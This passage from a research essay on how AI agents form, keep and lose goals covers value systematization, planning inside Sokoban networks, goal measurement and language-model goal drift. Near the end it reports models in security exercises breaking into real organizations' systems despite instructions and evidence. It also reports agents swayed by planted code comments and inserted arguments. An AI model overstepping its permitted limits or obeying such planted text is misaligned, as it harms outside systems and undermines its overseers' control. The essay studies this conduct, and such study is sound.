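Another commenter asks why it is a problem that people often go with whichever feeling is stronger. Ngo answers that separate rules can leave a person with no definite view. For example, someone may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, and wrong to push a man onto the track to stop it, yet also think that using a lever makes no moral difference. Ngo expects capable minds to notice and correct thinking that "doesn't make sense".

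A woman who lies on Monday and tells the truth on Tuesday hasn't made a logical error. She has a practical reason to be more consistent if she needs to plan ahead or if other people rely on her, but in many everyday cases neither is true.

Ruthenis objects too, although he had earlier proposed a nearly identical model. An agent that values three things for their own sake may discover a fourth that explains all of them, but he sees no reason why it should start to care about the fourth instead. Its desire for simplicity would have to outweigh the values being replaced, and the simplest option would be to have no values at all.

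He now prefers another explanation. People think about the world at several levels, from individuals up to whole economies, and they translate what they care about from one level to another. In simplified notation:

U′(e) = Σ P(s | e) × U(s)

Here e is a broad state, such as an economic boom, and s is a detailed state that might come with it. U(s) is how much the agent values the detailed state, and U′(e) is the value it should give the broad one. Suppose an agent cares only about whether its friends Alice and Bob have jobs, and assigns a value of 1 to each friend who has one. If each friend has a 95% chance of a job in a boom and an 80% chance in a slump, U′ is 1.9 for a boom and 1.6 for a slump. The agent will therefore try to bring about a boom, even though it cares about nobody else in the economy.

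An ideal agent would continue to treat the boom as a means to an end. Ruthenis thinks systematization happens largely because people reuse such translated goals so often that they forget what the goals were for, and start to value prosperity or humanity for its own sake.

Ngo agrees that forgetting probably plays a part, and that an agent with a perfect world-model could keep its translated goals as means. But real agents have imperfect world-models, and learning a broader concept can change the narrower ones. People could see before Darwin that animals suited their surroundings, but his theory changed what they meant by "suited". Similarly, students who develop strong political views may start to feel differently about friends who disagree.

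Ruthenis concedes that people are messy and uses a machine as an example instead. In it, someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute has no reason to want anything else after learning what the whole machine does. Ngo replies with a gear that repairs itself by replacing its atoms. "This gear" becomes hard to define, but "the gear that drives the piston" is still simple, so the person may come to care about that instead. Ruthenis would say that the person has only found out what they valued all along.

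Bem and Cushman disagree about people's preferences in much the same way, and the question is no easier to settle here. A devaluation test could at least show whether an agent still values a broad goal only as a means. If economic growth stopped helping Alice and Bob, an agent that wanted growth only for their sake would lose interest once it found out, while one that had come to value growth itself would keep pursuing it. But the test couldn't show whether forgetting or a wish for simplicity had caused that change in values.

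Ngo ends the exchange by claiming that an agent will systematize its values to the extent that it values simplicity, or to the extent that it has an incomplete world-model and wants clear preferences across many situations. Ruthenis doubts that even people have a strong preference for simplicity. People do sometimes leave a difficult partner for an easier one, but he thinks most changes in values are not like that.

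### People who claim a single value

Another objection is that people who claim to have one master value may be wrong about themselves. One commenter suspects that many self-described strict utilitarians have a somewhat confused verbal part that argues for welfare, fights their other motives and sometimes suppresses them. A second commenter compares the stated principle to a map and the person's real values to the territory, and says that someone who follows the principle against her real values will probably feel bad.

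The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found something like this when he asked people about disgusting acts that harm nobody. In one of his stories, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were as likely as the other groups to say that such stories bothered them, but they were the only group out of twelve in which a majority (73%) tolerated the man's behaviour. Their principle about harm had changed how they judged the act, though it still disgusted them.

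Ngo answers that some people systematize far more than others, and that this difference needs an explanation. He also thinks it undesirable to systematize one's values completely or not at all, and says nobody has a theory of how much is right. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a stated principle controls what a person does. His answer would be more convincing if the woman with the jumper could lie for her grandmother's good without feeling guilty.

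*Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) describes how older values can resist being absorbed into broader ones. Ngo treats an agent's goals as parties to a negotiation, much as shard theory does, and counts the wish to systematize as one of the parties. A goal that gained influence early can keep some of it, and often becomes easier to satisfy later. For example, an adult with a salary can easily buy the telescope she wanted when she was ten. She also has a reason to honour her younger self's wishes, because if she ignores them, her older self may ignore the wishes she has now.

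So how far the agent's values merge depends on which goals it started with and how well those goals can bargain. The proposal requires goals to be somewhat aware of their situation and to care about their own survival. Ngo admits that this is less plausible for simple goals than for something as complex as a world-view.

### Goals as models of how the world should be

The standard way to describe a fully systematized agent is with a utility function. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) instead proposes a **goal-model**, which is the same kind of thing as a world-model except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be.

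Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they usually score every possible world by a few simple features, such as each person's welfare. He calls goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect designing a cathedral has a detailed picture of how the windows, vaults and spire should fit together, and she can see that the present spire is too squat. But she may have no idea how to score this cathedral against a very different one, let alone a hospital.

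This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that agents systematize to get clear preferences across many situations. The architect's picture helps her a lot when she is close to finishing the cathedral, but it barely helps her decide what to do if the money runs out.

Ngo takes the idea from predictive processing, a theory in which beliefs mainly predict what an agent will observe and goals mainly "predict" what it will do. A commenter describes a program that works a little like this. Its designers train it on recordings of Atari games, tell it to assume that the player wins, and have it make the moves it then predicts. It plays decently without scoring outcomes, but it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win. For example, if winning players tended to show off before their last shot, the program might do the same.

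### Selecting an option and controlling a process

An agent with a goal-model can keep comparing the world with that model and act to reduce the difference. Ngo uses a distinction from *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) to explain how this differs from choosing the highest-scoring option.

**Selection** means trying out or evaluating many options and keeping the best. Only the final choice matters, and looking at one option doesn't rule out the others. **Control** means steering along a single path, where every step matters and affects what is possible next. A heat-seeking missile has only one flight to find its target. *Control vs Selection* contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport someone to any point in space and back, so they could keep looking until they found the target.

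A controller may or may not represent its goal. Demski notes that an ordinary thermostat contains a target temperature, but that a device could correct its surroundings through many sensors without any one part representing the target. A guided missile may track its target in a simple world-model and still steer by a formula, without comparing possible flights. A chess program combines control and selection. Its play is control because it can't take back a move in a real game, but it selects each move by searching through many possibilities. The general-purpose search in Ruthenis's model selects in the same way.

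Demski gives no exact definition and finds exceptions to the ones he considers. For instance, defining selection as a process in which only the end result matters would exclude natural selection, which is clearly selection but never produces a final answer.

Ngo thinks control describes agents best when they are near their goals. A chief executive mostly keeps a company on course, but a student who hopes to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, so she first has to select a plan. A musician likewise chooses an instrument and a piece, then controls her playing as she performs.

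A commenter objects that choosing a career is still control in Demski's sense, because the student will have only one career. A better example of selection would be a dancer who learns six dances and asks her coach which is best. This seems right, but the student can still compare careers in her imagination, as the chess program compares moves before making one.

### Identity as a source of goals

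On this picture, an agent selects a goal and then steers towards it. Ngo suggests that the criteria for selecting goals come from another control process. People have ideas about themselves, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful", and they keep adjusting their lives to fit them. They choose goals and plans that suit the identity they want to keep.

This changes how values lead to goals. In Ngo's earlier account, a goal is an outcome that puts a value into practice, so someone who values music might aim to hear more of it. If she also thinks of herself as a musician, hearing more music won't be enough, and she may decide to learn a difficult sonata. Her idea of herself helps select the goal, and her goal-model of how the sonata should sound then guides her practice. Her identity can also help her stay committed, since giving up the sonata would make it harder for her to keep seeing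 herself as a musician.

A controller can reach its target by getting a false reading. A thermostat above a candle, for example, will leave the room cold because it measures the candle's heat. Ngo notes that people protect their identities partly by avoiding evidence that contradicts them. Someone who thinks of herself as generous might protect that identity by giving more to charity or by no longer opening letters that ask for money.

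When a commenter asked where identities come from, Ngo answered that people prefer new ones that fit the old, and that the process starts with what the brain found rewarding. A well-developed identity can then withstand a lot of punishment, as when people under torture refuse to renounce who they are. This account fits the evidence from rats and toddlers, but it doesn't explain how a history of rewards becomes an idea such as "I'm a good person". People might infer such an idea from their own behaviour, as Cushman and Benson-Tilsen suggest they do with goals.

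Ngo calls goal-models a fairly undeveloped idea. He says he doesn't know what a world-model is, which makes its counterpart, the goal-model, hard to define. He compares a world-model to a parliament, whose members disagree and bargain before passing a law, but he has no settled account of how the parts of a model reach agreement. He also doesn't say how to measure the distance between the world and a goal.

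Risk is a particular difficulty, because the architect may have to choose between a low vault that is certain to stand and a high one with a 10% chance of collapse. A utility function can weigh these against each other. Ngo thinks such comparisons feel like the wrong way to think about great artists, who refuse to compromise on their vision, but the masons working under the vault would probably want the risk to be weighed.

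Identities can also conflict. A woman who thinks of herself as both honest and kind still has to decide what to tell her grandmother when the truth would hurt, and Ngo gives no rule for which identity should take priority.

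## Game-playing networks that learn to plan

Ruthenis's agent is hypothetical, but researchers can look for signs of planning inside real trained networks. The clearest results so far come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone. The network planned routes for the boxes before moving them, even though its designers had given it no planner and no model of the game.

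This is the closest anyone has come to directly observing an agent begin to represent what it is working towards. But the researchers found only a plan, and an agent can have a plan without a goal it could exchange for another.

### Sokoban and the network

The board has 64 squares, some of them walls, with four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull one or push two at once. A box in a corner therefore can't be moved again, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

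The network earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Training made the network more likely to choose moves that led to more reward. After 250 million steps of practice, it solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this design in 2019. It is a recurrent network, so it feeds its own activity back into itself, which gives it a kind of memory. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates all of them three times before each move. Guez's team had noticed that such networks solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few moves first, which suggests that they may use the extra time to plan. But a large collection of heuristics might also have produced good play, so Bush and colleagues examined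 the network's internal activity.

### Reading future moves

If the network plans, its activity should show where a box is going before the box moves. For each square, Bush and colleagues looked in this activity for the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever.

They used **probes**, small separate programs that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each possible answer, a probe multiplied the network's 32 numbers for a square by fixed weights and added the results to get a score. Such a simple program can't work out a route by itself, so if it predicts well, the network has probably done most of the computation. For comparison, the team trained similar probes on the board instead of the network's activity.

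Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". The team therefore used F1 scores, which combine how often a probe is right when it gives an answer with how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. These are the ranges across the four directions for the network's middle layer:

| What the probe predicts | Reading the network | Reading the board |
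|---|---|---|
| Box pushes, from one square | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Box pushes, from a 3×3 patch | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Player's steps, from one square | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Player's steps, from a 3×3 patch | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

The one-square comparison is easy to beat because a probe that sees a single square of the board has almost no information. The 3×3 comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large.

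Instead of a list of moves, the network seems to store its plan as a map that records which direction the player will take from each location, but not when the player will get there. Even with access to a whole layer at once, probes trained to predict the player's move a set number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes that read the board.

### How a plan develops

To see how the arrows formed, Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for the first five moves in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra updates. The arrows tended to predict the network's later moves more accurately with each update. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, and several could grow at once.

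The network also dropped bad routes. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the player off from another box. A few updates later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the network first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

A further test used levels with a corridor. One box stood next to a target at the entrance, and another box and target were at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target immediately earns a point but blocks the corridor, so the player has to move that box out of the way first. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the network needed to stand still for three moves to do as well. This makes sense if the network has to extend a route back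 from the far end before that route can affect the first push.

When Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in some levels but kept to its original plan in others. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. That would be a simple form of commitment, like that of the bold agent in Tileworld, but the evidence is only a handful of examples.

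### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows affected what the network did. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box could. The network normally chose the short route.

They then changed the network's activity on particular squares:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the 32 numbers for a square, w is the probe's 32 weights for the answer the researchers wanted, and g′ is the result. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. The change counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random patterns of similar size.

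| Layer changed | Player's path | Random pattern | Box's route | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Middle | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Last | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns varied a lot in their success, but they worked surprisingly often, so simply disturbing the network can make it take the long route. The probes' patterns worked much better, especially in the last layer. In the examples the team examined, new arrows also appeared along the long route, which suggests that the network had made a new plan and was following it.

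### When planning appeared in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and trained new probes for each copy. The arrows became readable early and then improved slowly. They also counted how many of 1,000 harder levels each copy could solve only if it stood still for five moves first. Copies with clearer arrows generally gained more from the extra time.

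This suggests that the network began to benefit from thinking time because it had begun to form plans. The correlation can't prove this, since both abilities might have improved simply because the network was getting better at Sokoban. The altered routes strengthen the evidence by showing that the finished network uses its arrows to decide where to go.

At the start of training, nothing in the network represented a route. Training used reward to adjust its weights, which came to produce a map of future pushes that guided the player. Unlike Cushman's baby, the network didn't need to infer a purpose from watching its own behaviour. Ruthenis predicted that varied training would favour explicit goals, and this network, trained on 900,000 different levels, fits that prediction. A proper test would also need a network trained on only a few levels, for comparison.

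The result doesn't depend entirely on the recurrent design. Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in a network of 24 blocks that passes information only forward. It predicted box pushes best around the tenth block and the player's steps best around the sixteenth, as if it first worked out where the boxes should go and then how the player could get behind them.

### How the network builds a route

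Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of the same recurrent design, trained for 2 billion steps. They could read its plan without probes. Each of the 32 numbers belongs to a channel, which works like a transparent sheet laid over the board. One channel, for example, lights up at the squares from which a box will move down. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 held parts of routes.

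The connections between channels make the routes grow. If a square in a "right" channel is active, the connections activate the next square to the right, and so on. Other connections extend routes backwards from the targets. The network has learned a small piece of a world-model, because these connections encode the fact that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right.

Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it so that another can grow. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

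To test whether these channels mattered, the team erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. The network then solved 57.6% fewer levels. It solved 10.5% fewer when the team erased the other 37 channels instead, and 41.3% fewer when they erased 37 randomly chosen route channels.

The mutual suppression between routes was in place after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more networks that had started from different random weights. All five had a design suited to grids, however, and networks with other designs might plan differently or not at all. Even in the network they studied most closely, 21 channels had no clear meaning, and the team couldn't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

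One of their experiments shows that an agent can represent part of its goal and leave the rest implicit. The network usually takes whichever route connects first, although the small penalty for each step might have taught it to compare the lengths of routes. The first to connect tends to be the shorter one, since routes grow at a steady rate. The team gave the network a head start on two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, so that each had two squares left to grow. It chose the longer one. The network's preference for short routes is therefore an implicit goal, produced by the speed at which routes grow.

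### Whether AI agents could find the same results

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used the Sokoban study to test automated research. They gave a team of six AI agents a trained network and asked whether it formed plans, but withheld the original findings and blocked internet access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings (75.8%), compared with 6% to 19% for other automated research systems. The agents were better at finding probes that worked than at using them to change the network's behaviour, and they missed that plans grow from both ends.

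This is only modest support for the original study. The agents started with an already trained network, so their work can't show whether planning would emerge again. The two papers also share an author, Stephen Chung. The language models behind the agents may have been trained on the 2025 paper, though if so, it is odd that they missed one of its most striking results.

### A plan without a replaceable goal

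A satnav could find the way to the nearest petrol station from anywhere, and avoid closed roads, without letting the driver enter another destination. It would represent a route and the place where the route ends, but not the goal of reaching petrol stations, which would be built into how it works.

The Sokoban network resembles this satnav. Several of its channels mark the targets, and it builds routes backward from those squares. In a narrow sense it has explicit goals, because it represents a particular box reaching a particular square and uses this to choose its moves. If the target were elsewhere, the route would end there instead. But there is no evidence that the network could aim for a different kind of outcome, such as lining the boxes up against a wall. A general-purpose search could take either kind of outcome as its goal.

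Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their network a **mesa-optimizer**, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They have good evidence of the reasoning, but the goal is harder to establish because the network's tendency to join boxes to targets could be built into its connections in the same way as its preference for short routes.

When Bush and colleagues removed the player from the board, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, even though nothing could push the boxes. They take this as a sign that it searches for ways to achieve the goal of connecting boxes to targets. But a greylag goose that has started rolling an egg back to its nest also finishes the motion if the egg is taken away. Forming a route whenever a box and a target are in view could be a similar reflex, even though the route itself is a real plan.

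An earlier study came closer to changing a network's goal. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues examined a network that moved a mouse through mazes towards cheese. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The team found eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was. They could send the mouse towards other places by changing the activity in these channels, though not reliably.

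This shows that a goal's location can be partly redirected. It doesn't show that the researchers gave the mouse a new goal, because they may only have changed where the network registered the cheese. A tourist with a misprinted map will walk to the wrong street but still want to see the museum. To show that an agent's goal can change, researchers would have to alter what it pursues while keeping its picture of where everything is accurate.

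### A devaluation test for a network

A version of the devaluation test could do this. Suppose a Sokoban network trains on levels that have both red and blue targets, and more targets than boxes. Pushing a box onto a red target earns 1 point, pushing one onto a blue target earns 0.7, and pushing a box off a target loses the points it earned. The network should learn to prefer red targets when the distances are similar.

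The researchers would then hold the player still while boxes slid by themselves onto red targets. One copy of the network would now lose a point for each arrival, while a control copy would still gain one. Both copies would keep learning from what happened without making any moves. This phase is like letting the agent in the cheese example eat bad cheese away from its lever.

Finally, the researchers would switch off all learning and let both copies play ordinary levels. If the first copy sent its boxes to blue targets while the control still preferred red, the first copy's choices would depend on the current value of red targets. Researchers can't watch a toddler plan which cartoon to choose, but here they could watch the arrows to see whether routes to red targets never formed, or formed and were then replaced by routes to blue ones.

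However, the network might pass the test because watching the boxes slide could teach it a simple aversion to red, which would stop it from forming routes there. Adding a level where a box already sits on a red target might help rule this out. Pushing the box off would now earn a point, since the reward for putting it there has become a penalty. A network with only an aversion to red might leave the box alone, but one that used the outcome's new value should push it off.

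The network Bush and colleagues studied has one output that chooses moves and another that estimates future reward. The estimate is used to guide training, so lowering it for red targets would not by itself change the network's moves. The network would probably still form detailed plans to reach red targets, even when it estimated that they would bring no reward. A language model is easier to redirect because someone can state a new goal in words.

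### Whether goals can be measured

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any test can measure an agent's goals objectively. They think a measurement shows only how well a particular model fits the agent.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent by how well its behaviour matches the hypothesis that it is maximizing a given utility function. A mouse that wanders through a maze at random gets a low score for seeking cheese, while one that always takes the single best turn gets a high score.

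Rajcic and Søgaard object that many goals predict the same turns. The mouse may want cheese, this particular piece, or just to stop being hungry. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the problem. Their simulated agent earned a reward for reaching any square in a goal area. With a one-square area, the agent scored 37.8 for pursuing the reward. With four squares, it scored 18.9, but about 35 when the method could search for the goal that best fitted its behaviour. The agent always headed for the same part of the area, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the one it had trained on.

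The Sokoban network raises the same problem. It may be trying to get boxes onto targets, to cover up the targets, or to make two lines of arrows meet. Nothing in the game required it to distinguish between these. A well-chosen test can rule out some descriptions of its goal, as the red and blue targets would, but finer ones will always remain.

Rajcic and Søgaard's case against looking inside networks is weaker. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks of sorting points into groups, and gave the networks' weights to another program. That program did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can achieve the same thing in many ways.

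But those networks sorted points and never had to act. The program also compared fixed weights across many networks, whereas the Sokoban probes read the activity of a single network as it played. Failing to find a goal with one method is a null result, like an animal's failure on a devaluation test. The five networks that Taufeeque and colleagues compared did learn similar ways to build routes, though networks with different designs may have less in common.

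Rajcic and Søgaard's most useful evidence is work by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracks how far the animal has got through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. The Sokoban network is similar in that it clearly represents how to reach an outcome but may not separately represent why the outcome is worth reaching.

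They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first trying to decide what the agents' goals are. This could reveal that an agent does something harmful, which may be all its developers need to know. It would help less in distinguishing a storing agent from a computing one, because the two press the same lever until the cheese goes bad. To think of spoiling the cheese, a tester needs a guess about the agent's goal.

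## Language models that reason about their goals

Anyone can give a language model a new goal by typing it, which isn't possible with the Sokoban network. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When it works as an agent, it reads its instructions, writes out its reasoning, takes an action such as running a program, reads the result and repeats the cycle.

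A language model that reasons about its goals can have both implicit and explicit ones. Its implicit goals are tendencies that training leaves in its weights, such as writing polite emails or cautious code. Its instructions or its own reasoning can also state a goal in words, such as "find the cheapest train to Leeds", but those words are an explicit goal only if they guide what the model does.

Explicit and implicit goals depend on each other in a language model. The model follows written instructions because training built a tendency to follow them into its weights, so a goal stated in the instructions controls action through a tendency that isn't stated there.

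### Why long tasks favour goals in words

Developers now train models on tasks with many steps and reward them for the final result. The goal changes from task to task. It might be to fix a bug without touching the rest of the program, or to summarize forty reviews. No fixed habit works for both, so the training strengthens whatever makes the model read the goal and choose steps that lead to it. Ruthenis predicted that varied training would do this, although here the developers make it easy by writing the goals out.

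Long tasks also reward commitment to a goal much more than short ones do. Suppose a model has a 1% chance at each step of permanently losing track of its goal. It will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time, but a 200-step task only 13% of the time. A model with a 0.1% chance will finish them 99% and 82% of the time, respectively.

### When words and weights disagree

A tendency learned in training can still override a stated goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three coding models on instructions that conflicted with other values, with arguments against the instructions placed in code comments. The models broke instructions that went against security or privacy more readily than instructions that protected them, and they tended to break instructions more often as the work went on. Someone could therefore invent a security problem to make a model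 ignore its instructions. One exception to the pattern was Grok Code Fast 1, which drifted away from protecting privacy.

Written reasoning can also weaken a tendency. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a small model given extra training on mostly harmful examples. The training shifted the model's answers towards self-interest by 21 percentage points when it answered immediately, but by only 5 points when it first reasoned for 256 tokens. When all the examples were harmful, reasoning reduced the shift from 40 points to 20, and much longer reasoning reduced it only to about 17.

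Part of this is a ceiling effect, since reasoning raised even the model trained without harmful examples from 84% acceptable answers to 97%, which left less room for differences to show. But the tendency was clearly still in the weights, and a test that always let models reason first would have missed most of it.

### Describing a tendency

Some models can describe a trained tendency without having been taught to. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models only on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky decisions. When they asked a model to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, trained on examples of insecure code, could state that the code it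 wrote was insecure.

A follow-up, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), found that a tiny change to a model's weights is enough to produce this ability. Adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity could also reproduce the full effect.

In another experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for each feature, as someone might care three times as much about a flat's light as its size. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. By contrast, people who infer their goals from their own behaviour, as Cushman describes, have to observe that behaviour first.

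*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that language models can't reliably describe themselves without special training, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models in ordinary use describe themselves in generic terms. This is unsurprising, because nothing in their training selects for accurate self-knowledge.

A model can accurately describe its own behavior without having that behavior as a goal. Similarly, a man can truthfully say that he interrupts people even though he never aims to and may be trying to stop. A model's world-model can include the fact that the model is risk-seeking without that fact influencing its choices. The same small change inside the model may produce both the risky choices and the description, in which case the description doesn't cause the choices.

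To show that a model had adopted risk-taking as a goal, researchers could remove its trained tendency to take risks and leave the description of that tendency in its notes. If the model then planned a holiday along dangerous roads, the description would be causing that choice.

### Whether agents keep a stated goal

Researchers call it **goal drift** when an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this by having four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. News stories and emails then pushed the other way, without ever directly telling the model to change its goal. The score was:

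drift = b − p

Here b is the share of available money the model put into suitable stocks without pressure, and p is the share under pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, drift was 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. It almost disappeared when the instructions called the goal the model's "one and only" and told it to ignore the alternative. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of loose instructions, just as a human manager might buy greener stocks if everyone at the fund kept asking for them.

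In a harder test, the models had to pursue profits as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch back to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. This tests whether a means can turn into an end, much as Ruthenis thinks people forget what their goals were for. Drift grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens. The models were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

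To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long but meaningless message. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. They then kept the first phase but replaced the model's side of it with nonsense, and drift increased with the amount of nonsense. It seems the models were copying their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. That makes the drift look more like a habit than a new value. But GPT-4o mini also usually named the wrong goal when asked for its goal at the end of the hardest runs.

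In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which have since been replaced. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, the models showed practically no drift after 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued in the same direction. Some named the correct goal but still struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the correct goal, and GPT-5 mini needed very explicit instructions.

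Menon and colleagues also edited the instructions after 15 steps, changing the goal from profits to emissions without announcing it. This comes close to testing whether the words control the action. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually switched. As with a failed devaluation test, it is hard to say why some models didn't switch. They may not have detected the edit, or their earlier actions may have had more influence than the new instructions.

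In ordinary work, drift can be mundane. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that keeps searching for something it has already found, and a checking agent that rejects good answers because it accepts only perfect ones. In both cases, a subgoal has replaced the goal it was supposed to serve.

Models can fail more severely on longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reviews a test in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business, in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed, and these rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly related to how full the model's working memory was.

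### Whether written reasoning causes the action

A goal in a model's reasoning can control what the model does only if the reasoning affects the action. The reasoning could instead be a justification that has no effect on the action, like a reason a person makes up after acting.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a model that had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square in a small grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through, so much of the reasoning came after the model had in effect decided. Where the reasoning also announced a decision, the announcement typically came 523 tokens after the preferred move had settled.

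Changing the text still changed the move. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different position on the grid, it assigned 60–67% probability to the move that matched that reasoning, and only 13–17% to the move it had made from its actual position. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if the probability of its eventual move was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was at least 95%. Adding an irrelevant sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases.

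So the reasoning influences the action, but the model can largely settle on a move before explaining it. Occasionally the reasoning fails to guide the action at all, as in three cases where the model correctly reported a wall in front of it and walked into it anyway.

How much the reasoning matters also depends on the model and on how researchers measure it. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models deciding whether to intervene. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but much of that change came from disrupting the usual format. The content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest effect.

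A strong effect of reasoning on action isn't always desirable, either. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), researchers inserted a wrong argument into the reasoning of a model doing simulated household tasks, and the model followed it in 81.75% of 400 cases. Training the model to compare good and bad actions reduced this to 28.25%. Without this training, the model's reasoning had more control over its actions, which also gave more control to anyone who could write in that reasoning.

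### Pursuing a task into the real world

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined four cases in which a stated goal had too much control over what models did. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to it, and they broke into the systems of real organizations. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

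The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the task, the model had clearly recognized about 1% as real. Some gap is reasonable, since the instructions had led the model to expect a simulation. But its judgement also changed during the task. The researchers paused the record at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might about 88% of the time soon after it settled on a harmful plan, but only around 15% of the time fewer than 200 actions later.

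The researchers also reran the moment when the model was committing to its plan, with stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often as before, in a little under half of runs. Only a direct statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

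A reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise became less effective as the model took more turns after reading it. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% after one turn, and 40% after three. Its own recent actions seem to have led it to continue, as with the fund managers that copied their earlier trades.

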